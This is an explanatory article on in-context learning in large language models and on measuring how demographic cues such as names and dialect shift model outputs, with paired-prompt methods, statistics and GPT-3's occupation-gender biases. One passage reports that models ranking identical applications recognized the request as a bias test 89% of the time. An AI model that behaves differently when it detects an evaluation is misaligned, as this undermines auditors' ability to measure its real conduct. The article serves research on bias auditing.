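# Few-shot learning in large language models and the sensitivity of outputs to demographic cues in prompts

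## How a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt

Few-shot learning, also called in-context learning, is the ability of a large language model to do a task after receiving a few worked examples. The user writes the examples above the new case, and the model continues the pattern without being retrained. A large language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has set so that the network predicts what comes next in a text. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on models of this kind. Few-shot use became common after 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported how OpenAI's model GPT-3 performed on dozens of language tests it had not been specifically trained for.

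A prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including system instructions from the company running the service, examples, stored notes about the user, earlier conversation and the question itself. Examples work because the answer depends on the whole prompt. Prompts also often contain details that signal something about a person, such as a name, a dialect or a stated religion. Because of the same dependence, those details can change what the model writes or decides even when they have nothing to do with the task. Researchers have measured such changes since GPT-3.

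### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To produce text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

$$p(t_1, \ldots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

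During training, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages. After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the prompt changes from one use to the next.

GPT-3 in this form is a base model, trained only to predict text. An aligned model, such as a chat assistant, has had further training to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. A base model continues the text in whatever way looks likely, so it has no particular tendency to follow requests. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening of a news article, it often treated the opening as a tweet and wrote replies. They fixed this by placing three earlier news articles in the prompt.

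### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot

Those three articles are demonstrations. A demonstration, or shot, is one worked example in the prompt, with an input and its answer. Brown and colleagues define their settings by the number of demonstrations:

- **Zero-shot:** the prompt holds an instruction in ordinary language and no demonstrations.
- **One-shot:** the prompt holds an instruction and a single demonstration.
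- **Few-shot:** the prompt holds as many demonstrations as fit. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which typically left room for 10 to 100.

None of these methods changes the model's weights. In fine-tuning, the older alternative, developers collect thousands of labeled examples and use them to update the weights for one task.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) uses a short prompt to show how few-shot prediction works. The task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The first line reads "Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative". The second has the same form, with the review "Beautiful film." and the label "Positive". The third gives the review "Amazing." and ends after "Sentiment:", without a label.

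Call the inputs of the demonstrations $x_1, \ldots, x_k$, their labels $y_1, \ldots, y_k$, and the new input $x$. Here $k = 2$. The model's answer is the label $y$ that maximizes

$$p(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

In practice, the experimenter looks at the probabilities for the token after the final "Sentiment:". Suppose "Positive" gets 0.30 and "Negative" gets 0.10, with the rest spread over every other word in the vocabulary. Rescaled to sum to one, the two labels get 0.75 and 0.25, so the answer is Positive. Without the first two lines, the expression reduces to $p(y \mid x)$, the zero-shot case. In the formula, the first two lines are earlier tokens on which the next one depends, and nothing marks them as examples or their labels as correct.

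### What size added

Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of the model, from 125 million parameters up to the full 175 billion, so that they could see how the benefit of demonstrations changes with scale. One of their yardsticks was SuperGLUE, a standard collection of eight language tests. The average scores for four of the sizes, with 32 demonstrations per test in the few-shot column, were:

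| Parameters | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |

Few-shot accuracy rises with model size. Its lead over zero-shot accuracy also grows, from 9.6 points in the smallest model to 15 in the largest. On the official test set, the largest model scored 71.8. BERT-Large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

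A good part of the 15-point gain in the average came from the model picking up what an answer should look like. In WiC, one of the eight tests, the model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's zero-shot score on it was zero. Guessing on a yes-or-no question scores about 50, so the model was not producing usable answers. With demonstrations it reached roughly the level of guessing, which alone accounts for six or seven points of the gain.

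Results on artificial tasks are harder to explain that way. In one task, the model had to remove random symbols from a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". The full GPT-3 got 8% right with an instruction alone, 45% with one demonstration and 67% with a hundred. With a hundred demonstrations, the 13-billion-parameter version got 27% right and the smallest got almost none right. No version could restore words that had been spelled backwards.

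Demonstrations did not always help. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues suspect that one example was not enough for the model to recognize the fill-in-the-blank format.

### Order, balance and wording

The GPT-3 results are averages over many prompts, so they don't show how much the outcome can depend on a prompt's details. Zhao and colleagues tested sets of four film reviews as demonstrations, in every order, on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. For one set, changing only the order of the labelled reviews made accuracy range from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. With two demonstrations, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

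"Calibrate Before Use" traces the instability of few-shot learning to three biases. The model favors labels that are frequent in the prompt (majority-label bias). It also favors labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias), and this can override the majority. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Finally, the model favors words that were common in its training text (common-token bias). On a topic test with fourteen equally frequent categories, GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

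Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the tilt and divides it out:

1. Keep the demonstrations and replace the new review with a string that carries no sentiment, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label. An even-handed prompt would give 50% each. The two-review prompt above gave 61.8% Positive, which leaves 38.2% for Negative.
3. For each real review, divide the label probabilities by these baseline figures and pick the larger result.

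A review that scores 0.55 for Positive and 0.45 for Negative would normally count as positive. After calibration, the scores are 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the review counts as negative. With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for Positive from 50% to 61.8%.

Calibration produced large gains where the prompt had been lowering accuracy. When the full GPT-3 sorted news stories into four topics with four demonstrations, calibration raised its accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the spread between different sets of demonstrations from 10.9 points to 1.3. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, where the full model already scored 95.6%, calibration changed almost nothing. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes later variants, including one that replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, because an empty string can represent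 real input poorly. Estimates of the model's bias toward certain answers can be wrong with either version when the input consists of several sentences.

Even after calibration, accuracy depends on the order of the examples. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four example film reviews on models of different sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, and calibration raised the scores but left a wide spread. Orders that worked well on one model also did not reliably work well on another. One order scored 88.7% on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, but 51.6% on a version about half that size. The rankings of the 24 orders on the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

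Larger models are less sensitive to example order on some tasks. For the full GPT-3, the spread across orders was only 0.6 points on film reviews, though Lu and colleagues could afford to test just two sets of reviews with twelve orders each. The spread was still 7.3 points on telling subjective from objective sentences. Their workaround has the model generate unlabeled practice inputs, then selects an order under which its answers aren't concentrated on one label. This improved accuracy by a relative 13%. Four years later, *Order Matters* (2025) found that order still has a sizable effect and that orders which work everywhere are hard to find.

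A researcher who tests for bias by swapping in demonstrations about a different demographic group may also alter the balance, order or wording of the examples. Any of these can change the model's answers even if the group itself has no effect.

### Do the labels have to be right?

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models need correct labels in their demonstrations. If a model learned the task from those labels, wrong ones should severely hurt its performance. The study used 26 datasets and six models, ranging in size from 774 million parameters to GPT-3. It ran each model with a direct method, which scores the label given the input, as in the formula above, and a channel method, which scores the input given the label. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations. In one condition the labels were correct, and in another they were drawn at random from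 the possible labels.

Replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Examples with either correct or random labels usually produced better results than no examples. In three of four follow-up comparisons, examples whose labels were all wrong kept most of this benefit. In the fourth, the performance of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fell by nearly 10%.

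Other changes to the demonstrations lowered performance far more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the direct method and by at most 2 under the channel method, which doesn't have to produce a label. Removing the labels altogether was worse than using random words, so the pairing of an input with a label is itself informative. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help mostly by showing what inputs look like, which answers are possible and how the two are laid out.

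The finding covers only tasks that a model can learn from its training text, such as sentiment, paraphrase and common-sense questions, so the demonstrations only have to indicate which skill to use. Some models under the direct method also scored barely above chance on many datasets, so wrong labels had little room to lower their scores.

A model has to rely more on the examples in its prompt when the task contradicts its training. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave six models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for a new sum. The expected answer, also one too high, never appeared among the answers in the prompt, so the models could not succeed by copying. All six learned to add the extra one to some degree, and accuracy rose with the number of examples. Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) and Phi-4 (14 billion)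 were nearly perfect with eight examples, which would not have been possible if they had ignored how inputs and answers were paired.

### Learning a task or recognizing one

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learns a task from scratch when given examples in its prompt or recognizes a task it learned in training. They write that the answer may fall somewhere between the two and vary by task. The ability to translate must come from training, since a few dozen sentence pairs are not enough to teach a language. Unscrambling letters or using an invented word looks more like new learning.

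The later experiments fit that graded view quite well. Giving the examples random labels does little harm to performance on familiar tasks, which suggests that the model recognizes the task rather than learning it from the examples. A model does need the examples to do off-by-one addition, but the task combines two operations that models can already perform, adding and counting up by one, so the skill isn't entirely new.

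#### Induction heads

An attention head is a component of a language model that lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens. An induction head is a pair of attention heads, in successive layers, that together continue a repeated pattern. For example, if each word is one token and a text contains "Zorba blue" and later "Zorba" again, the pair makes the model more likely to predict "blue" next.

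1. At the token "blue", the head in the earlier layer attends to the token just before it and copies the identity of "Zorba" into the information stored at "blue".
2. At the second "Zorba", the head in the later layer looks for a position that carries the mark of a preceding "Zorba". It finds "blue".
3. That head copies "blue" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The mechanism needs two layers because "blue" and the second "Zorba" have nothing in common until the first step links them. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) credit Olsson and colleagues (2022) with tracing most in-context learning to this circuit, and they study experimentally how the circuit forms during training. In a simplified model with two attention layers, they proved that training can move the weights along only 19 directions and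 found that three of these produce the induction head. The model's errors drop when the head appears, and the time the head takes to form grows with the square of the prompt's length.

A two-layer toy model is much simpler than GPT-3, and the account doesn't fully explain the film-review prompt. The basic circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it, but "Amazing" occurs only once in that prompt.

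Ye and colleagues found a version of the circuit that partly closes this gap. When the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model does off-by-one addition, its early layers compute the ordinary sum. At each answer in the examples, one group of heads detects that the number differs from that sum. At the final equals sign, a second group retrieves this discrepancy and writes "plus one" into the computation. When the researchers replaced the output of six heads in the second group with what those heads produce during normal addition, accuracy on off-by-one sums fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the correct ordinary sum every time instead. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference. Three other models contain similar circuits. The copying mechanism can therefore extend from tokens to simple functions, at least in arithmetic and a few related puzzles.

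#### Implicit Bayesian inference

On another view, the model behaves as though it were estimating which task produced the prompt. Min and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Xie and colleagues (2022), in which demonstrations let the model recover a hidden concept that it met in training. Writing $D$ for the demonstrations and $c$ for a possible task, the prediction is a weighted average:

$$p(y \mid D, x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c, x)\; p(c \mid D, x)$$

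Each demonstration shifts probability toward the tasks likely to produce it. This helps explain the random-label result, because film reviews followed by "Positive" and "Negative" strongly suggest sentiment classification even when the labels are wrong. It explains the effect of order less well. If the demonstrations are independent draws from one task, an ideal Bayesian reasoner gives the same answer regardless of their order, but GPT-3's answers changed with the order.

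Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. If the tasks in a family differ in only a few respects, the model's estimate of the current task should occupy a small part of its internal state. They gave prompts built from factual relations to Llama-3-8B, which represents each token with 4,096 numbers at every layer. They altered the prompts so that the demonstrations no longer shared one relation, then copied in selected parts of the internal state from a run on the intact prompt. Copying 68 to 73 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the remaining dimensions restored none. When they inserted the state for a different relation, the answers moved toward that relation.

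This is good evidence that the model holds a compact representation of the task, but it doesn't show that the model forms that representation by Bayesian updating. The mathematical part of the argument concerns linear regression, and Tang and colleagues say they have not recovered the full circuit.

#### Task vectors

A task vector is a compact representation of a task, taken from a model's internal state on one prompt and inserted while it processes another. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure with pairs of opposites. The prompt lists hot → cold, up → down and day → night, and ends with "dark →". The experimenter records the model's internal state at the last arrow, then inserts it at the arrow of a new prompt that contains only "big →". This makes the model give an opposite.

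Dong and colleagues propose that the inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration, blended from the original ones. In the simplified models they analyze, one attention layer estimates the task as a matrix, the sum of $y_i x_i^{\top}$ over the demonstrations. With one demonstration, the matrix is $y_1 x_1^{\top}$ and every prediction is a multiple of $y_1$, so a single task vector should fail on one-to-one mappings that send different inputs in different directions. They built such tasks and found that task vectors fail on them in full-sized language models too. They also found that inserting several vectors into few-shot prompts improved results across a range of tasks.

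The mechanisms also seem to be in different parts of the model in some cases. In Llama-2, Ye and colleagues found the heads for "plus one" in layers 29 to 31, whereas earlier researchers had found the heads that carry task representations before layer 20. The term "in-context learning" seems to cover several circuits, so a result about one kind of task may not hold for another.

### Prompts in present use

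Most people now use aligned models, which need only an instruction for much of what GPT-3 needed demonstrations to do. They can write a news article on request, without three sample articles to keep them from writing tweets. Demonstrations may still help when the instruction is clear, but even in GPT-3 their benefit varied by task. On Winograd schemas, which test whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, GPT-3 scored 88.3% zero-shot and 88.6% few-shot.

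The off-by-one experiment shows that examples still help newer models when the task is unfamiliar. Its prompts contained only sums, with no instruction, so it doesn't show whether an example such as 1+1=3 would help a model that had already been told to add the numbers and then add one. The result also may not hold for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and so have another way to find out what a task requires. Examples probably help most where a rule or format is hard to put into words, and least where the model already does the task well, but the effect would need to be measured for each system.

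The prompt still affects the output in the same way. When an assistant has a memory feature, software inserts stored notes about the user into the prompt. Earlier chat messages, retrieved documents and the operator's instructions are also added to the prompt. If $c$ stands for all of this and $x$ for the current question, the model computes $p(y \mid c, x)$, with the weights fixed as before. Alignment training can teach a model to give an operator's instruction more weight than a pasted document, but the model receives both as tokens in one sequence.

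Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, put prompting and retrieval in the same framework as older statistical methods that adjust a prediction to the case at hand. In their notation, context $c$ selects a set of effective parameters $\theta(c)$, and the system predicts with $f(x; \theta(c))$. For simple models with fixed features, they prove that adjusting the parameters explicitly is equivalent to adjusting them implicitly through context. Their motivating example is a clinical model, which should not treat every patient alike. A patient's age belongs in $c$ when it bears on the diagnosis, but $c$ can also include the patient's first name, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. Brown and colleagues relied on this conditioning when they gave GPT-3 text about people of different genders, races and religions and examined how the model continued it.

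## What a demographic cue is and how its effect is measured

A demographic cue is any part of a prompt that signals a person's gender, race, religion, age or similar characteristic. An explicit cue states the characteristic, while an implicit cue only suggests it, so any effect of an implicit cue depends on associations the model learned in training.

| Kind of cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated identity | "User is a Black male" |
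| Name | "User name is Tyrone" |
| Title or pronoun | "Ms. Hernandez", "she" |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days" |
| Affiliation | Membership in a society of Black engineers |
| Chat history | An earlier question about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power |

The examples of a stated identity, a name, a dialect and a chat history come from *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026). "Ms. Hernandez" comes from *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025). The Escalade question mentions neither race nor gender, but it serves as a cue for a Black man because it comes from a dataset that records the demographics of the people who wrote the messages.

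Implicit cues also carry other information. A name can suggest age or social class, and a dialect changes the wording of the request itself. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) treats chat history as the most realistic cue, because every message after the first has one. But a chat history also has a topic, and a model that has just discussed a Cadillac may answer a salary question differently for reasons unrelated to race. Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group can lead to opposite conclusions about bias.

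### Where the cue sits

A cue can sit in the demonstrations, in the description of a person whom the model judges, or in what the model knows about the user. One prompt for each place (the first two are invented):

- **Demonstrations.** A few-shot prompt for loan decisions opens with four worked examples, such as "Greg earns 52,000 dollars and owes 4,000. Decision: approve". All four applicants have men's names. The new application at the end has no name.
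- **The person judged.** "Lakisha Washington has a college degree and six years of experience in sales. Should we invite her to an interview? Answer yes or no."
- **The user.** A stored note gives the user's name as Tyrone. The user then writes that he has had unexplained weight loss for two days and asks whether to see a doctor.

Where the cue appears in the prompt determines who bears the consequences. Lakisha Washington may never learn that a model read her application, while Tyrone receives the advice himself. In the loan prompt, the names belong to people whose cases are already settled, and the experimenter tests whether those names affect the decision about someone else.

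### Paired prompts and the résumé experiment

Researchers usually measure the effect of a cue with paired prompts, which are identical except for the cue. The outcome gap is the difference in average output between the two versions, such as a difference in the share of "yes" answers or in the average recommended salary.

The method comes from experiments on employers. British researchers had been sending out matched fictitious applications since at least 1970. In the best-known American version, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They sent two stronger and two weaker résumés to most ads, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped any, such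 as Maurice and Jerome, that people in a street survey did not link to the expected race.

Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

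Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names over affiliations because they thought an affiliation was especially likely to convey more than race. They acknowledge that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that many Black Americans don't have distinctively Black names. To check whether employers were reacting to social class, they compared each first name's callback rate with the education of mothers who had given their children that name, and found little relationship.

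An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so the experiment had to put the names on different résumés and rely on random assignment to even out the differences. A model keeps nothing between separate requests, so a researcher can submit the same résumé under every name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* with 12 hiring profiles and 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They did the same for loan applications and emergency-room cases.

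Models can recognize a test too, if both versions appear in one prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five recent models to rank four applications that were identical except for names from four racial groups. The models ranked them as tied every time, as they did when only a hobby or a neighborhood differed. When asked what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie between identical texts is weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants, so the researchers took their ranking results from sets of applications that also differed in quality.

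### When a difference is bias

Suppose a prompt describes a 30-year-old who has had sharp pain low in the abdomen since the morning, and asks which tests to do first. If the patient is a woman, a good answer includes a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the womb can cause such pain. Changing "woman" to "man" should therefore change the answer, since a good answer for a man would leave that test out.

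Sensitivity is any change in output that a cue causes, whether or not the change is wrong. A model that recommends a pregnancy test to a woman but not to a man with the same pain is sensitive to sex, and appropriately so. Bias is an outcome gap in a task where group membership should not affect the answer. The model would show bias if it also sent the man to hospital and told the woman to wait a day. Personalization means adapting an answer to what the model knows or infers about the user. If the woman is the user and a stored note gives her sex, recommending the test to her is also personalization. If the model has to infer sex from a first name alone, it may guess wrong and leave out a test the patient needs.

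Paired prompts measure how sensitive a model's answers are to a demographic cue, but calling that sensitivity bias requires a judgment about whether the answer should depend on the group. Many researchers make this judgment in advance by choosing questions where the group should not matter. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, use medical, salary and legal questions whose right answers don't depend on the user's race or gender. Other researchers rely on human raters. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, assembled 323 pairs of medical questions that differ only in a person's identity or other context, and had raters assess both answers together. Graders in a similar exercise, reported in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, decided that the two answers should not differ in 91% of pairs, so a difference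 might be appropriate in the other 9%.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that the field has too often treated every difference as bias. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 reward a model for ignoring group membership. Yet the compulsory draft in the United States applies to men and not to women. A shop that bans headwear can refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but may have to accommodate a hijab. The researchers built eight sets of 2,000 questions, half of which call for different treatment and half for equal treatment. They score a model on two measures:

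$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{\text{correct distinctions}}{\text{questions that call for one}}$$

$$\text{CtxtAware} = \frac{\text{correct distinctions}}{\text{correct distinctions} + \text{distinctions where equal treatment was right}}$$

The second measure is necessary because a model that always made distinctions could do well on the first. Four of the eight sets are descriptive and have factual answers, such as what the law allows. The other four are normative, so a reader can reject their answer keys without making a factual mistake. Their questions depend on values, such as whether an occupation should try to recruit more Black Americans.

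Models do poorly on such questions. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on the normative sets. Having the model decide whether a case called for a distinction before it answered gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, compared with four other prompting methods. The extra step may also make models draw distinctions more often in general. DiffAware can't rule that out because it counts only the questions where a distinction is right.

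### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give a formal definition of an idea close to the paired test. A decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Unlike measures that compare rates between whole groups, the definition concerns one individual at a time. In symbols, a predictor $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if

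$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other group $a'$. Here $a$ is the person's actual group, and $x$ stands for the other observed facts about the person. $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction that the person would get if the group were $a'$ and everything that depends on the group had changed with it, while unobserved background factors stayed the same. Both sides concern the same person, because both condition on the facts as they are.

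One of their examples is a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer therefore overcharges this group without using race. The pricing does not meet the definition, because the same person in a different group might have driven a car of another color and paid less.

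A paired prompt measures the direct effect of a demographic cue but not effects that run through other details in a person's file, such as the color of their car. If a researcher changes the stated race in an insurance prompt but leaves the applicant's red car in place, a model that prices by car color gives the same answer both times. A zero gap between paired prompts is therefore a weaker condition than counterfactual fairness.

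Applying the full definition requires deciding what else would have been different. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises this as a difficulty, because someone has to choose which alternative worlds count and what makes one close to the actual world. For example, it isn't obvious whether an applicant born into another racial group would have lived in the same neighborhood or gone to the same college. Paired prompts avoid the question by holding the rest of the text fixed, which is a major reason they are so common.

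### Telling a gap from chance

In a hypothetical test, a model reads each of 1,000 job applications twice, once under name A and once under name B, and each time answers yes or no on whether to interview the applicant.

| | Yes under name B | No under name B |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes under name A** | 480 | 40 |
| **No under name A** | 10 | 470 |

If name A gets a yes 52% of the time and name B 49%, the outcome gap is 3 points. The standard error estimates how much a measured gap typically differs from the true gap because of which applications were sampled. By convention, a gap counts as detected if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error.

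Treating the answers as two separate samples gives

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{1000} + \frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points and includes zero, so this analysis detects nothing.

For the paired analysis, score each application +1 if only name A gets a yes, −1 if only name B does, and 0 if the answers agree. The average score is still 0.03, but its standard error is

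$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 - 0.03^2}{1000}} \approx 0.007$$

where 0.05 is the share of pairs with different answers. That is 0.7 points, and the interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4. The paired analysis detects the gap.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the gain for two models that answer the same questions, and the reasoning carries over to one model with two versions of a prompt. The variance of a difference is

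$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

Strong applications tend to get a yes under both names and weak ones a no under both, so the covariance is large. Pairing subtracts this shared variation, which has nothing to do with the names, and leaves the split among the 50 applications where the name made a difference. A fair coin tossed 50 times would split 40 to 10 or more unevenly, in either direction, about once in 42,000 tries. In a similar count by Bertrand and Mullainathan, 111 employers favored the White applicants, 46 favored the Black applicants, and the rest treated them equally, mostly by calling back none of them.

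The comparison fails if the groups end up with different applications. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made this mistake when they reran part of their hiring test with reworded instructions. The new wording appeared to shift the results against Black names by 0.32, but the Black names in that subset were on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the shift fell to 0.01.

The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 applications are independent. If a researcher made them by filling in 20 templates, they provide much less information than 1,000 separate cases. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similar answers within a group of related questions. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. If the paired standard error in the invented example also tripled, it would be 2.1 points,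 and the gap of 3 would no longer count as detected. Using only two names creates a similar problem, because the result may reflect those names rather than the groups. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 names for each combination of race and gender from each of their three name lists.

Testing many groups and tasks produces false positives. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, of which about two would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if names had no effect. None was significant after they corrected for this. But a null result only rules out effects the test could detect. With additional data for hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black names above about 0.05 positions. The limits for lending and triage were 0.13 and 0.23 positions, so penalties smaller than these remain possible there.

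### Comparing the cue with a harmless rewording

A significant gap shows that the edit changed the answers, but not that its demographic meaning was responsible, because small changes of any kind can affect a model's output. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as colons, spacing and capital letters, across 53 tasks. The median difference between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points of accuracy, and the largest, on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median difference of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

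Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. On one science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% when the researchers scored it by the probabilities of the answer options. When another model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. But individual answers can change even when average accuracy stays level. Human graders checked answers to 300 of the questions and found that for 27% of them, whether the answer was right depended on the template. A paired test for bias compares individual answers, so this instability can affect its results.

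Newer models are still sensitive to surface changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. Of the word-level changes, such as typos and split words, the most damaging lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5, both released in 2025. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in ordinary use.

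In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) propose comparing each demographic edit with one that should not affect the answer. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%, so the 14.9% alone is not strong evidence that gender affects the diagnosis.

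A harmless edit should change about as much text as the demographic edit it is compared with, since longer paraphrases change more answers. Yang and colleagues made this adjustment when they reran a medical triage study on two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 tests found a larger effect than paraphrasing, and all five involved adding expressive language, such as "really" and exclamation marks, rather than changing gender. The standard may be somewhat too strict, because paraphrasing a medical case can slightly change its meaning, and the samples were small.

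The share of changed answers also doesn't show which way the answers changed. In the invented hiring example, swapping the names changed 50 answers in 1,000, or 5%. Suppose a harmless rewording also changed 50, 25 from no to yes and 25 from yes to no. The two edits would have the same flip rate, but only the names would produce a gap. A test for bias therefore needs to compare gaps as well as flip rates.

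Yang and colleagues did find a directional effect in a different task, in which Alibaba's Qwen3 models decided whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5. This shift rarely changed the final answer because the log-odds varied widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20. For the larger model, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. For the smaller model, tested on fewer biographies, the difference was not significant, so an audit that recorded only the chosen profession would have missed the bias.

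## GPT-3 completes sentences about gender, race and religion

Brown and colleagues published a preliminary analysis of GPT-3's biases alongside its few-shot results. Their prompts were sentence openings about some kind of person and included no demonstrations. Because GPT-3 was a base model, its continuations largely show which words appeared together in its training text.

### Occupations

Brown and colleagues put 388 occupations into the prompt "The {occupation} was a", as in "The detective was a". They compared the probability that the next word indicated a man, such as "man" or "male", with the probability that it indicated a woman. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. Legislators, bankers, professors emeriti, masons, millwrights and sheriffs leaned strongly male. Midwives, nurses, receptionists and housekeepers leaned female.

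To measure how strong the lean was, they averaged the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{\text{jobs}} \log \frac{P(\text{female} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{male} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

A negative score means that the occupations lean male on average. Brown and colleagues also ran the test with "competent" or "incompetent" before the occupation.

| Prompt | Mean log ratio | Typical ratio, female to male | Female share |
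|---|---|---|---|
| The {occupation} was a | −1.11 | 0.33 | 25% |
| The competent {occupation} was a | −2.14 | 0.12 | 11% |
| The incompetent {occupation} was a | −1.15 | 0.32 | 24% |

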